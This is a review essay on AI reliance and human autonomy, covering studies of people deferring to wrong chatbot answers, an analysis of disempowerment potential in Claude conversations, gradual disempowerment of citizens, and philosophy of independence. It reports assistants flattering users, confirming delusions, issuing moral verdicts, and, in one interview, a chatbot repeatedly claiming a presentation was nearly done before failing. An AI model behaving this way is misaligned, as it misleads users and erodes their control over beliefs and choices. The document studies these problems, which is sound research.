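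In another experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants for each correct answer and told them immediately whether they were right. These people rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for people without payment or feedback. But they got only 45.5 per cent right when the chatbot was wrong, compared with 64.2 per cent when they had to answer without it. Payment and feedback made people think harder, but a wrong answer from the chatbot lowered their accuracy at least as much as it lowered everyone else's.

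These results don't show that people had become worse at reasoning. In the second experiment, which tested time pressure, everyone could use the chatbot on all the questions but one. People with unlimited time got that question right 46.9 per cent of the time, about the same as those who had worked alone throughout the first experiment, so they could apparently still reason without the chatbot when they had to. But each experiment lasted only one session, and people who accept a chatbot's answers for years might eventually forget how to work out their own.

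Professionals follow wrong advice too. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assess mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20 per cent of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent. Experience helped, but wrong suggestions still often misled these specialists in their normal kind of work.

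### When people become more able

AI can also leave people better at working alone. In *Learning Not Cheating*, Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025) had people practise writing cover letters with or without an AI writing tool. Those who practised with the tool put in less effort but later wrote better letters without it, and they still had an advantage the next day. The researchers think people learned from the tool's good examples. This may work better for writing than for mathematics, where a pupil can copy a correct answer without understanding why it is correct.

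At Harvard, Kestin and colleagues (2025) compared an AI tutor with a well-taught physics class in which students solved problems together. The 194 students studied one topic with the tutor and another in class, and took a test after each. They learned about twice as much with the tutor, in less time. The teachers designed the tutor to take students through each problem one step at a time, and gave it worked solutions to reduce its mistakes. As in the Turkish experiment, each test came soon after the lesson.

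Tutoring programs that predate chatbots have been studied for longer. Kulik and Fletcher (2016) reviewed 50 controlled evaluations and found that the typical program raised test scores by 0.66 standard deviations, enough to move an average student ahead of about three-quarters of the class. The gains were much smaller on standardised tests than on tests that researchers or teachers wrote to match the program, so students may have learned the program's own exercises better than the subject.

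The customer-support study also offers some evidence on the third figure. The software that suggested replies occasionally stopped working, and Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond used these outages to see how staff managed without it. Staff still handled customers' problems faster than they had before using the system, especially those who had followed its suggestions most closely. They had apparently picked up some of the methods of the company's best agents, whose conversations the software had learned from. The outages were short and unplanned, so they are weak evidence of how staff would cope if the system disappeared for good. These workers also had far more chance to learn than a programmer who pastes in code and moves on, because they read each suggestion and decided whether to send it, hundreds of times a week.

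## Why might users, managers and governments fail to notice the decline?

People find out what they can no longer do when the AI stops working, but most systems rarely stop. Until one does, users might complain about the decline, managers might see it in the people they are responsible for, or governments might find it in national statistics. Any of these warnings can fail even if everyone is honest.

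### What people hand over to an AI assistant

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on users. It analysed 1.5 million conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 on Claude.ai, the consumer website for Anthropic's assistant Claude, to estimate how often an assistant might weaken people's control over their own beliefs and choices.

They define a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs about it are false, her value judgements are not really her own, or her actions do not match her values. They give the example of someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince her that the forest is only scrubland, or pressure her, without her noticing, into ranking economic needs above the forest. Or she might understand the facts and her own values, but ask the assistant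 to write her public comment and then send it even though it misstates her position.

A transcript rarely reveals a person's real values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured disempowerment potential. This is the risk that an exchange with an AI assistant distorts a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions.

| Kind of potential | A severe case | The most common form |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The assistant confirms a delusion, such as a government plot against the user | Flattering agreement with what the user already believes |
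| Value judgement distortion | The user relies on the assistant for moral judgements in general | Verdicts on someone's character, such as calling a partner "toxic" |
| Action distortion | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | Complete messages for the user to send |

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe reality distortion potential, occurred in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. Sharma and colleagues point out that at the 0.076 per cent rate, an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily.

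A company that tracked only the overall rate would also miss large differences between topics. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, as did about 5 per cent of those on health and on society and culture. The figure was below 1 per cent in software development, which made up about 40 per cent of all conversations.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that harm had already occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message. They found signs of harm from reality distortion in 0.048 per cent of conversations and from action distortion in 0.018 per cent, but none for value judgements. The true rates are probably higher, because people who regret following an assistant's advice have little reason to go back and tell it.

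Some users expressed regret after sending partners, relatives or people they were dating messages that the assistant had drafted. They wrote things like "it wasn't me". But most of those who had adopted a false belief expressed no regret, because they still held it. Some of them had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators.

In most of the conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, users had asked for what they got. They wanted to know whether they were in the wrong, what a partner really felt or what to write next, and seldom pushed back against the answer. A user doesn't feel she is losing control when the assistant is doing what she asked.

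### How far to trust the rates

Sharma and colleagues used Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations, because there were too many for people to read and privacy rules would have prevented them from doing so. The smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, discarded conversations with little bearing on the question, such as purely technical work. The larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of potential.

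The researchers then compared the models' ratings with human ones. More than 95 per cent of Opus's ratings were within one level of the human rating. The small model kept almost 90 per cent of the conversations with moderate or severe potential, or with a circumstance that might make harm more likely, such as a user in crisis.

"Within one level" is a generous standard on a four-level scale. If Opus rates a conversation as moderate and a person rates it as mild, they count as agreeing, although only Opus's rating would add the conversation to the 8 per cent. Very low rates are also sensitive to small errors. If Opus wrongly gave the top rating to one harmless conversation in a thousand, those errors alone would exceed 0.076 per cent. The screening, however, lowers the figures by discarding some conversations that should count. Sharma and colleagues warn against reading the figures as precise.

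Sharma and McCain, two of the paper's four authors, worked for Anthropic when they wrote it, and they used the company's models to judge its product. Outsiders could not have obtained the data. Sharma and colleagues published their classification prompts, so other developers could repeat the analysis on their own assistants, where the rates may be quite different.

The study also provides little evidence about unaided ability. Its definition excludes lost skills unless people need them to see the world accurately, form their own judgements or act on their values. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a sailor who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS. A pupil who never learns algebra because a chatbot does her homework would probably not count either.

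To study changes over time, Sharma and colleagues used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025, because Anthropic keeps rated conversations for longer. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common over that year, with a sharp rise around June 2025. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards personal subjects cannot explain the whole increase. But the people who gave ratings may have changed. For example, if better models make fewer obvious mistakes, fewer people will rate conversations to complain about them, and personal conversations will make up a larger share of those rated.

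### Do users object?

Users mostly do not notice the decline. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, for all three kinds of disempowerment. The pattern was consistent across topics, so more generous ratings of conversations about relationships do not fully explain it.

Where harm seems to have occurred, approval depended on the kind of harm. It was well below average when users had acted against their own values or adopted judgements that were not theirs, partly because the researchers treated expressions of regret as a sign of harm. When users had adopted false beliefs, approval was above average. A developer who relied on ratings would see the dissatisfaction of people who regretted a message, but would count people with new false beliefs as satisfied.

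Ratings are an imperfect guide to what users prefer. Only some people give them, each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more cautious reply.

Users may also want to defer. A woman who dreads writing to her former husband may gladly let an assistant do it and agree with every word it writes. Patients defer to doctors, and Sharma and colleagues do not regard deference as harmful in itself. They acknowledge that the high ratings could reflect people's lasting wish to hand over some decisions. If so, many of the flagged conversations did no damage. The transcripts cannot show how many, though interviewing users some weeks later might help.

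Whatever the reason for the ratings, they matter because developers train assistants on human preferences. They typically build a preference model, a program that predicts which reply people would like best, and reward the assistant for replies the model scores highly. If people like replies that weaken their control, training could make such replies more common.

Sharma and colleagues tested this with 360 invented conversations, chosen from 3,600 candidates as the most likely to draw out a disempowering reply. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each. They then used a preference model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, to select the highest-scoring reply from increasingly large groups of them, which imitates increasingly strong training. They used Opus to judge whether each reply supported disempowerment, for instance by giving a moral verdict instead of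 asking the user what mattered to her.

The share of such replies among the favourites hardly changed, at least under the mild pressure of choosing among 32 replies. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, by contrast, a good that is missing from the score declines as the score rises. The result offers some reassurance that this preference model does not push assistants towards taking over people's decisions, but it also suggests that ordinary training will not correct the problem where it exists. The conversations were artificial, and Opus sometimes gave different verdicts on replies that seemed equivalent, so the test could have missed a small effect.

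### Preferences that shrink to fit

A thumbs-up records how someone feels about one conversation, but care homes and employers more often ask people how satisfied they are with an arrangement they have lived under for months or years. By then, people may have changed what they want to suit the arrangement.

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster analysed adaptive preferences, which shrink to fit the options a person has left. The title refers to the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster distinguished this adaptation from deliberate self-discipline, as when a Stoic trains herself to want only what she can have. Adaptation happens without the person choosing it, and usually without her noticing.

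He also distinguished adaptive preferences from learning. Someone who has lived in both the city and the country and learned that she prefers the country will still prefer it when she is free to choose either. An adaptive preference tends to reverse when the lost option returns.

The economist Amartya Sen used the same idea to argue against judging people's lives by how satisfied they say they are. He argued that people who have been deprived for a long time learn to take pleasure in small things and to want only what seems possible. In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), he described a survey taken near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. In the survey, 48.5 per cent of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health. Only 2.5 per cent of widows did, although widows in India were a particularly deprived group. The widows may have expected so little that their health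 seemed normal to them, or they may have been reluctant to complain to an interviewer. In either case, their answers were a poor guide to their health.

In the invented residence, the man of 84 still wanted to walk to breakfast in week ten. If the manager keeps refusing, the man may have stopped thinking about it a year later, and would then truthfully tell a survey that he is happy with the wheelchair. People who move in after the change will not miss a walk they never had. The residence's satisfaction score might therefore dip for a month or two and then recover, even though residents have not regained any choice.

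Based on Elster's point about reversal, the residence could offer the accompanied walk again as a check and see how many people accept. But this check only works while people are still able to walk. After weeks in a wheelchair, some might decline because their legs are weak, and their refusal would look like a settled preference for the chair.

The idea of adaptive preferences is also open to abuse. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes has criticised people who dismiss disabled people's reports of good lives as adaptive preferences merely because they assume such lives must be bad. An operator or researcher who overrules all contented residents further reduces their autonomy. High satisfaction is still evidence that people like an arrangement, but researchers would have to ask separately whether they had any alternative.

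### When managers mistake the indicator for the goal

The manager of the residence doesn't depend on surveys, because she can see for herself that the man of 84 no longer walks in the corridor. Yet because there are fewer falls, she may still believe that her residents are doing well. Accounting researchers call it surrogation when an indicator replaces the goal in someone's mind. For example, a manager responsible for customer satisfaction may begin to think of the survey score as customer satisfaction itself.

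Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and Bill Tayler named the effect in *Lost in Translation* (2012). In their experiments, people making decisions for a company tended to choose whatever raised the measure of its strategy, even when that choice worked against the strategy. Paying them according to the measure strengthened this tendency, but payment doesn't fully explain it. The tendency persisted when the researchers removed the payment, and even when people lost money by pursuing the measure.

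Choi, Hecht and Tayler think that people replace a hard question with an easier one. Instead of asking whether the residents are living well, a manager might ask how many fell this month, which is easy to check on a screen. Surrogation, or mistaking a measure for the goal, was weaker when the researchers paid people according to several measures of the same strategy, perhaps because it is harder to mistake any one of them for the goal. Using several measures would help in the residence only if one of them covered independence, and none of the three the council already uses does.

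In a later study, the same researchers found less surrogation among managers who had helped choose the strategy. Only discussing the strategy did not have the same effect. The manager of the residence took no part in either the discussion or the choice, because the council chose the figures and the operator bought the software.

Surrogation can occur without a financial incentive. Paul Black, Tom Meservy, Tayler and Jeff Williams (2021) found it in people who were only shown a measure and knew that it counted no more than the others towards their pay. This limits what employers can achieve with the flat wages that Holmstrom and Milgrom recommended. A carer on a flat wage has no financial reason to rush a resident, but if her handset displays the fall count every morning, she may still come to see her job as preventing falls.

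The American bank Wells Fargo is a well-known case outside the laboratory. Its strategy was to build long-term relationships with customers, and it tracked how many of its products each customer used. Under pressure to raise that number, staff opened accounts that customers had not asked for. Michael Harris and Tayler argued in 2019 that the bank's management had replaced the strategy with the measure. Staff were gaming the measure, but surrogation could explain why executives took the rising number as a sign of closer relationships. Executives also had financial reasons not to look closely, so the scandal is weaker evidence of surrogation than the experiments are.

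Some executives deliberately encourage surrogation, which means treating a measure as if it were the goal itself. Jeff Reinking, Vicky Arnold and Steve Sutton studied 27 managers and found that senior managers designed dashboards to focus their subordinates on chosen figures. Operational managers believed that well-designed dashboards improved their performance. They may be right when the figures cover everything that matters, but the same design leads managers to ignore anything the figures omit.

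The experiments dealt with business decisions, and none tested whether care managers stop noticing that residents have lost independence. But they suggest a simple safeguard. Jeremiah Bentley (2019) found less surrogation, or treating a measure as if it were the goal itself, when people could explain their decisions in words alongside the numbers. If the residence manager had to write down why she refused the man his walk, she would at least have to think about the walk.

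### Why governments respond to their citizens

A care home answers to a council, and a council answers to voters and to the national government. Governments might still correct a decline that everyone below them misses, because they need their citizens' support. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI could weaken that need. Two of them, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also worked on the study of Claude conversations.

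Kulveit and colleagues begin with two reasons why economies, cultures and states mostly serve people. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy, and the systems cannot function without them. A state needs workers to tax, officials to run its offices and soldiers to defend it. Even a dictator needs police officers who will obey him. Kulveit and colleagues cite historical research suggesting that states provided schools and extended political rights partly because they needed educated workers and willing armies.

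They think this dependence may protect people more than elections do, and is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it. AI could reduce this dependence in several ways. If software does most of the work, a government can raise its revenue from AI companies' profits instead of wages. If machines do much of the policing, fewer officers can refuse an order. If AI systems draft and interpret the laws, citizens may no longer understand them well enough to object.

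A firm that insists on human decisions may lose business to one that does not, and a country that limits its use of AI may fall behind its rivals. Firms and countries can each make sensible choices while people as a whole lose influence, even if no AI seeks power.

Trying to repair one part can also weaken another. Suppose wages collapse and the government gives everyone a generous allowance funded by taxes on AI. People have money again, but they now depend on a state that no longer needs their work. If it later cuts the allowance, they cannot put pressure on it by threatening to strike.

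Kulveit and colleagues support this with the example of rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes, and which they say are less responsive to their citizens as a result. Political scientists disagree about how strong that pattern is. Michael Ross reported in 2001 that countries more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and concluded in 2011 that oil and minerals had not generally made them more authoritarian. Norway was an established democracy before it found oil and has remained one. So governments don't always ignore citizens when their revenue doesn't depend on citizens' work, and existing institutions may offer protection. But oil states still need people as officials, soldiers and police, so they are only a partial test of what might happen if AI did those jobs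 too.

### Which national figures would change?

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people remain well off but have less and less say in what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to get necessities, for example because AI companies outbid them for land and energy. The usual national figures would look very different in the two cases.

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the goods and services a country produces. It rises when software produces more, regardless of who decides what to produce. Kulveit and colleagues expect strong GDP growth in the early stages, which could hide people's loss of influence. GDP could even keep growing while many people become poor, if AI companies spend enough on computing infrastructure.

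Life expectancy is calculated from deaths at each age. Better medicine could raise it even while a government ignored its citizens' wishes. Life expectancy would fall only if people began to go without food, heating or treatment.

The Human Development Index (HDI), published by the United Nations Development Programme, was meant to correct the narrow focus on income. It scores a country from 0 to 1 on health, schooling and income, multiplies the three scores and takes the cube root. The health score is life expectancy minus 20, divided by 65. The schooling score combines the years adults have completed with the years children can expect. Each extra dollar raises the income score by less as a country becomes richer.

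Suppose a country has a life expectancy of 80 and an income of $40,000 per person. Its adults have had 12 years of schooling on average, and its children can expect 16. Its Human Development Index (HDI) is 0.890. If AI then raises life expectancy to 84 and income to $60,000 while schooling stays the same, the HDI rises to 0.930, whether or not citizens can still vote their government out.

Sen helped develop the HDI, which omits freedom even though his own theory gives it great weight. The UN Development Programme published a Human Freedom Index in 1991 but dropped it after governments objected. Freedom was therefore left out partly for political reasons, not only because it is hard to measure.

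The HDI's measure of expected schooling might pick up an early change. Kulveit and colleagues expect people and firms to invest less in human skills once they believe that AI will soon replace them. If young people left education earlier as a result, expected schooling would fall. But the index counts years of schooling, so it would miss pupils who spend just as long at school but learn less.

The share of GDP that goes to workers would be more informative. Kulveit and colleagues say it has been around 60 per cent in the United States for over a century. It would shrink if AI replaced people in most jobs. The table shows how each figure would probably change.

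| National figure | People stay well off but lose influence | People struggle to obtain necessities |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | Rises | May still rise |
| Life expectancy | Rises or stays the same | Falls |
| Human Development Index | Rises, unless schooling declines | Falls, perhaps late |
| Workers' share of GDP | Falls if AI replaces workers | Falls |

Even the workers' share of income does not measure how much control people have over their work. A warehouse picker's wages count towards it in full even if software chooses her every movement, so it could stay at 60 per cent while people lost that control. It can also fall for reasons unrelated to AI, such as weaker unions. Kulveit and colleagues want statisticians to track measures including AI's share of GDP and the proportion of major company decisions that AI systems make, but governments do not routinely publish either figure.

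### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences doubts that society would drift into this decline without resistance. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the problem worse but not feedback that would slow it down. People organise, protest and change their minds, and such conflict has often redirected technology. He also argues that people respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. Just as a rumour can cause a run on a healthy bank, the expectation of powerful AI could provoke upheaval before the technology arrives.

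This is a serious objection to any prediction of a smooth decline, but Kulveit and colleagues do consider correction. They discuss using the state to restrain the economy and regulation to restrain AI, but argue that such efforts may backfire or meet strong resistance from those who profit. They also expect AI surveillance to make protest harder. They give reasons why correction could fail, but do not show that it would.

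Resistance also depends on people noticing a loss or expecting one. Workers who lose their jobs will notice, and drivers whose app cuts their pay may too. People who receive a good income, better health care and an assistant they like have less reason to organise. Jedlička's objection therefore seems strongest where AI causes visible harm, and weakest for the relative disempowerment that GDP would hide.

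Other objections question whether people lose influence when they stop being useful. Pensioners do little paid work, yet governments court them because they vote, so votes can protect people whose labour the state doesn't need. It is less clear that votes would protect a whole population in that position, since pensioners live alongside workers who expect to retire and have retired parents. AI might also strengthen citizens by explaining legislation to them or arguing on their behalf, and Kulveit and colleagues include such AI representatives among their possible remedies.

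The argument is also difficult to test. If growth and good public services are compatible with a hidden loss of influence, then neither can count as evidence against the theory. Kulveit and colleagues accept that researchers need better measures and don't yet know where the critical thresholds lie. Until somebody collects figures that could prove them wrong, their account is a plausible mechanism with partial historical support rather than an established trend.

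### Snapshots and trajectories

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the UN General Assembly set up in 2025, reached a similar view of the evidence in July 2026. It listed AI's effects on human flourishing and autonomy among the subjects on which it could not yet draw confident conclusions. Researchers have records of how much people use AI, documented harms and case studies, which the panel calls "snapshots". They lack evidence of how the effects accumulate, and do not understand well how individual conversations add up to changes in a society.

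The panel also thinks people's capacity is undermeasured. Standard frameworks count a country's inputs, such as investment, training programmes and institutions. The panel wants capacity treated as an outcome too, because relying on AI can change what people are able to do. Otherwise, a government could report record spending on AI training while its workforce became less able to manage without AI.

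These findings concern missing evidence and do not show that autonomy is declining. The panel's 40 members broadly agreed on a preliminary report, and a comprehensive one is due in 2027. But when it released the preliminary report, the United Nations (2026) stressed that governments that wait until the science is settled may miss their chance to intervene.

The study of Claude conversations has the same limitation. To protect users' privacy, Sharma and colleagues analysed each conversation separately, and even their figures for the whole year compare different conversations in different months. Suppose a man asks Claude in January to help with one difficult message to his sister, and by December asks it to write everything he sends her. Each request might look harmless on its own, and the study could not connect them.

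## Is less independence a loss if people are healthier, safer and richer?

Suppose the man who asks Claude to write everything he sends his sister now gets on with her better than he has for years. He no longer knows how he would have put things himself, and he doesn't mind. Whether he has lost anything worth keeping depends on why independence matters, and philosophers and disabled activists have given very different answers to that.

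### A skill that few people miss

Satellite navigation is a useful test of these answers because hardly anyone feels harmed by it. People waste less time, and some now visit places they would once have avoided for fear of getting lost. But it may weaken the skill it replaces. In 2020 Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot reported that, among 50 drivers, those who had used GPS most had worse spatial memory when they had to find their own way. Among the 13 drivers retested three years later, the heavier users had declined more. The follow-up group was tiny, and the drivers weren't assigned to use GPS, but suppose the effect is real.

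Sharma and colleagues count a lost skill as disempowering only when people need it to perceive, judge or act by their values. By that standard, a commuter who uses a navigation app to get to work has lost nothing important, but a mountain rescuer who can't read a map when her battery dies has lost a great deal. Other cases are less clear. A woman may always get where she is going without having learned how her town's streets connect, but she may then be unable to judge the council's plan to close one.

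The test works less well for institutions. Sharma and colleagues ask only whether people are empowered within their situation, and they accept that even a prisoner can be. The 84-year-old man in the invented residence understands why he is in a wheelchair, still wants to walk and asks to. He would pass the test even though the manager refuses his request.

### If only well-being matters

Welfarists believe that well-being is the only thing that matters fundamentally. In *Welfarism in moral theory*, Moore and Crisp (1996) defend this view against several critics, including Amartya Sen. Utilitarians, who add up everyone's well-being, are all welfarists, but Ng (1990) points out that not all welfarists are utilitarians. A welfarist could, for example, give more weight to the people who are worst off.

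The welfarist can ask anyone who disagrees to describe a loss of independence that makes nobody's life worse, now or later, and explain why it would be worth preventing. If the residents live longer, break fewer hips and enjoy breakfast as much as before, insisting on the walk may seem to put a principle above the people it was meant to help. Breaking a hip also makes people less independent.

However, welfarists disagree about what well-being is. Hedonists think it consists of pleasure and the absence of pain, so for them a man who is happy in his wheelchair has lost nothing unless he later suffers for it. Other welfarists think several things make a life go well, and in *The Elements of Well-Being* Brad Hooker describes a list that includes pleasure, knowledge, friendship, achievement and autonomy. Anyone who accepts this list can say that the man is worse off even if he is content. Sen's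 worry about people who have learned to expect little is therefore a problem for only some welfarists.

People also care about things that don't affect their own well-being. A resident might sit on the residents' committee for the sake of people who will move in after her death. David Sobel argues in *Well-Being as the Object of Moral Consideration* that an informed person should decide which of her concerns count when others weigh what to do. On his view, abolishing the committee could override something that matters to her even if her own life goes just as well.

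### What an outage costs

Even a welfarist who places no value on independence itself has to consider what happens when the system fails. In an invented example, a hospital makes 1,000 decisions about medicines a day. Before it had AI, staff got 5 per cent of them wrong. With AI they get 2 per cent wrong, but after some years their own skill has faded, and they would get 12 per cent wrong without AI.

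If the AI is unavailable for a share p of the time, the average error rate in per cent is 2 × (1 − p) + 12 × p, or 2 + 10p. This reaches the old rate of 5 when p is 0.3. On average, the hospital makes fewer errors with AI unless the system is down more than 30 per cent of the time, which no hospital would tolerate.

The last row of the table adds another invented case, in which staff keep their old skill by making one decision in ten without AI.

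| | Errors on a normal day | Errors on an outage day | Errors in a year with three outage days |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 50 | 50 | 18,250 |
| AI, and staff have lost skill | 20 | 120 | 7,600 |
| AI, and staff practise without it | 23 | 50 | 8,476 |

If all errors are equally harmful, the practice isn't worth it, because it causes 1,086 extra errors on normal days to prevent 210 on outage days. But suppose pharmacists can catch up to 60 errors a day before they reach a patient. Then no errors would reach patients without AI, or with AI and practice. With AI and faded skills, 60 would reach patients on each outage day, or 180 a year, even though the average error rate has fallen by more than half.

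The average hides how much damage an outage can do, because harm can rise much faster than the number of errors. An outage can also hit many organisations at once. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including some in hospitals, so a hospital could not count on its neighbours to take its patients. For most drivers, a navigation outage means a few wrong turns, so a welfarist would see little reason to make them practise with maps.

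### Choosing as part of a good life

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill granted that someone might be "guided in some good path, and kept out of harm's way" without using his own judgement. He then asked what such a person would be worth as a human being. He answered partly that people develop perception, judgement and self-control only by making choices, just as they develop muscles only by using them. He also thought that what suits most people may not suit a particular person, and that this person is better placed to find out what does.

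These are claims about consequences, and the evidence only partly supports them. The Turkish pupils who used an ordinary chatbot learned less, as Mill would have expected, but the people who practised cover letters with AI learned more with less effort.

Mill's other claim, which doesn't depend on such results, is that individuality is one of the elements of well-being. A life that somebody else has planned is therefore missing something even if it turns out well. This view puts Mill, a utilitarian, close to the welfarists who include autonomy on their list. But he didn't think people should work everything out for themselves, and he called it absurd to live as if nobody had learned anything before. He would probably have accepted a device that picks the route to a destination the driver has chosen, but not one that also picks the destination.

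Joseph Raz, a later liberal, argued that autonomy depends on the range of options a person has. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he imagined a man trapped in a pit with enough food, whose only choices are ones like whether to eat now or a little later and whether to scratch his ear. The man makes choices all day, but he isn't autonomous. The same reasoning applies to a care system that lets residents choose tea or coffee from a trolley but never lets them use the kitchen.

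None of this shows how much choice is worth compared with safety. Some people find choosing a burden, and a resident who is glad not to have to decide the breakfast timetable may have more energy for choices she cares about.

### Living under a kind master

The political philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people can be unfree even if nobody ever stops them from doing anything. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit, 2026) starts from the Roman contrast between a slave and a free citizen. A slave with an indulgent master may do as he pleases all day, but only because the master allows it.

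Pettit says a person interferes in someone's choice by removing, replacing or misrepresenting an option, or by credibly threatening to do so. Anyone who can interfere more or less at will dominates that choice, even if they never do. For example, an employer who could fire an employee for speaking about politics dominates that choice even if he lets her say what she likes. Pettit thinks domination is clearly objectionable when it affects basic liberties, which are the choices people need to flourish in their society, such as managing their own affairs. He thinks the law should protect these liberties well enough for people to look each other in the eye without good reason for fear or deference.

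On this view, the man of 84 would have been no freer if the manager had kindly agreed to his walk, because the decision would still have been hers. Residents who never asked to walk are in the same position, though they may not know it. Pettit requires the dominating party to know that it has this power. That suggests the dominating party is the operator, which can change the software's instructions, rather than the software.

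Pettit distinguishes freedom from self-sufficiency, so on his account a driver who can't read a map isn't less free for that reason. The driver's freedom depends instead on who could cut off or distort the navigation signal. Until May 2000, the American armed forces deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate than their own. The United States has since said that it won't do so again, but the promise doesn't remove its power to degrade the signal. A phone that also receives signals from European, Russian and Chinese satellites protects its owner better, because no single government can then mislead the owner as easily.

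Pettit wrote the paper in reply to Niko Kolodny, who thinks the deeper complaint is about being ranked beneath another person. As Pettit explains Kolodny's view, only individual people can be ranked this way, so a resident can be the manager's inferior but not a company's. Replacing the manager with an impersonal timetable might therefore remove Kolodny's complaint, even though the operator would have as much power as before. Many workers might prefer a machine to a supervisor who enjoys giving orders, but they would still have no say in what the orders are.

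Other critics object that a large enough group could always gang up on anyone, so nobody would ever be free. Pettit asks only for adequate protection, which avoids this conclusion but leaves open how much is enough.

### Controlling one's own help

Disabled people who campaigned to leave institutions also came to think that independence was about power. In *Independent Living and Our Organizations*, Ratzka (1997) writes that independent living means having the same choices and control in everyday life as people without disabilities, not doing everything by oneself. He warns that those who see disabled people as sick try to protect them, and limit their lives in the process.

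The activist and sociologist Irving Zola objected to how rehabilitation professionals defined independence. In *The Independent Living Movement* (1988), he recalled that people with mobility problems worked through fear and pain to climb stairs again, then heard that they must always climb them to stay strong and independent. Gerben DeJong had similarly argued in 1979 that someone who dresses in 15 minutes with help and then goes out to work is more independent than someone who takes two hours to dress alone and stays at home.

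If the man of 84 would rather let a carer dress him in six minutes and spend the rest of the time in the garden, the change makes him more independent in DeJong's sense, but it is a loss because the software made that choice for him. Rewarding a care home for the number of residents who dress unaided might lead carers to refuse help to people who want it.

*It's MY life* (Bracking and Cowan, 1998) contrasts care, where the carer decides what needs doing and when, with personal assistance, where the disabled person gives the instructions. Many disabled people wanted personal assistance once they could afford it. In 1988 the British government set up a fund that let them employ their own assistants. It expected the fund to help 400 to 500 people, but by the end of 1992 the fund was supporting about 18,000.

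The United Nations committee on disability rights takes the same approach in its *General comment no. 5 (2017) on living independently*. It counts the freedom to sleep in or choose what to eat as part of independence, and warns that even a private home can have the features of an institution if people have little influence over who helps them. A woman's home may have those features if its sensors summon a stranger whenever she gets up at night.

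But people can control their help only while they have it. The British government tightened the rules for new applicants to the Independent Living Fund in 1993 and closed it in 2015, transferring responsibility to local authorities. People who can't manage without help are especially vulnerable to decisions like this. Many of them could never become able to manage alone, which is a reason to give them secure legal rights to support.

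### How other people make autonomy possible

According to relational theories of autonomy, people can depend on others and still decide for themselves. People learn to make decisions from parents, friends and teachers, and oppressive treatment can damage that ability. Catriona Mackenzie, in *Relational autonomy*, distinguishes three aspects of autonomy. Self-determination concerns people's freedom and opportunities, and self-governance concerns their ability to make choices that fit their own values. People have self-authorization when they regard themselves as entitled to decide and others treat them that way.

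A loss of self-authorization is easy to overlook. After months of asking permission, a resident may still have opinions about breakfast but no longer think they count. Restoring the old breakfast hours wouldn't be enough. Staff would have to ask for his opinion and act on it until he believed they meant it.

The theory also helps with people who seem to choose their own subordination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* gives the example of excessive deference to other people's wishes. Philosophers disagree about whether careful reflection is enough to make such a choice autonomous. Mackenzie's distinctions allow someone to be autonomous in one respect but not in another, so nobody has to classify that person as simply free or oppressed. But the theory doesn't settle whether someone is autonomous overall when these respects conflict, and it could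 encourage outsiders to overrule people they think lack self-respect.

### When people feel more capable

Many people who use AI every day say that it has made them more independent. For *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), Beacock, Xu and colleagues studied 51 daily users in New York, Berlin and Singapore between April and July 2025. Participants recorded examples of how they used chatbots, then gave interviews of about two hours at home or at work. Most said they felt more able to shape their own lives, for instance by finishing tasks, understanding their emotions or dealing with other people. Fewer felt more able to influence institutions.

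They seemed to care more about these gains than about errors. An American business owner asked a chatbot to make a presentation for investors. It repeatedly told her the work was nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting. She made the presentation herself but kept using the chatbot, which she also credited with helping her leave a religious cult.

Her night's work was an unplanned withdrawal test. She passed, but nobody knows whether she would have done better a year earlier. Other participants worried about losing ability. One man noticed himself turning to a chatbot for a simple sum. A woman who had long doubted herself kept revising emails with ChatGPT because she assumed its version must be better than hers. In Mackenzie's terms, the tool may have improved her emails while weakening her belief that she was entitled to judge them.

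People whose lives were unstable gained the most. One woman, who had lost a parent and drifted away from friends and family, used a chatbot as an adviser, nutritionist and "big sister". Whether this made her more autonomous depends partly on whether the chatbot helped her find other people or replaced them.

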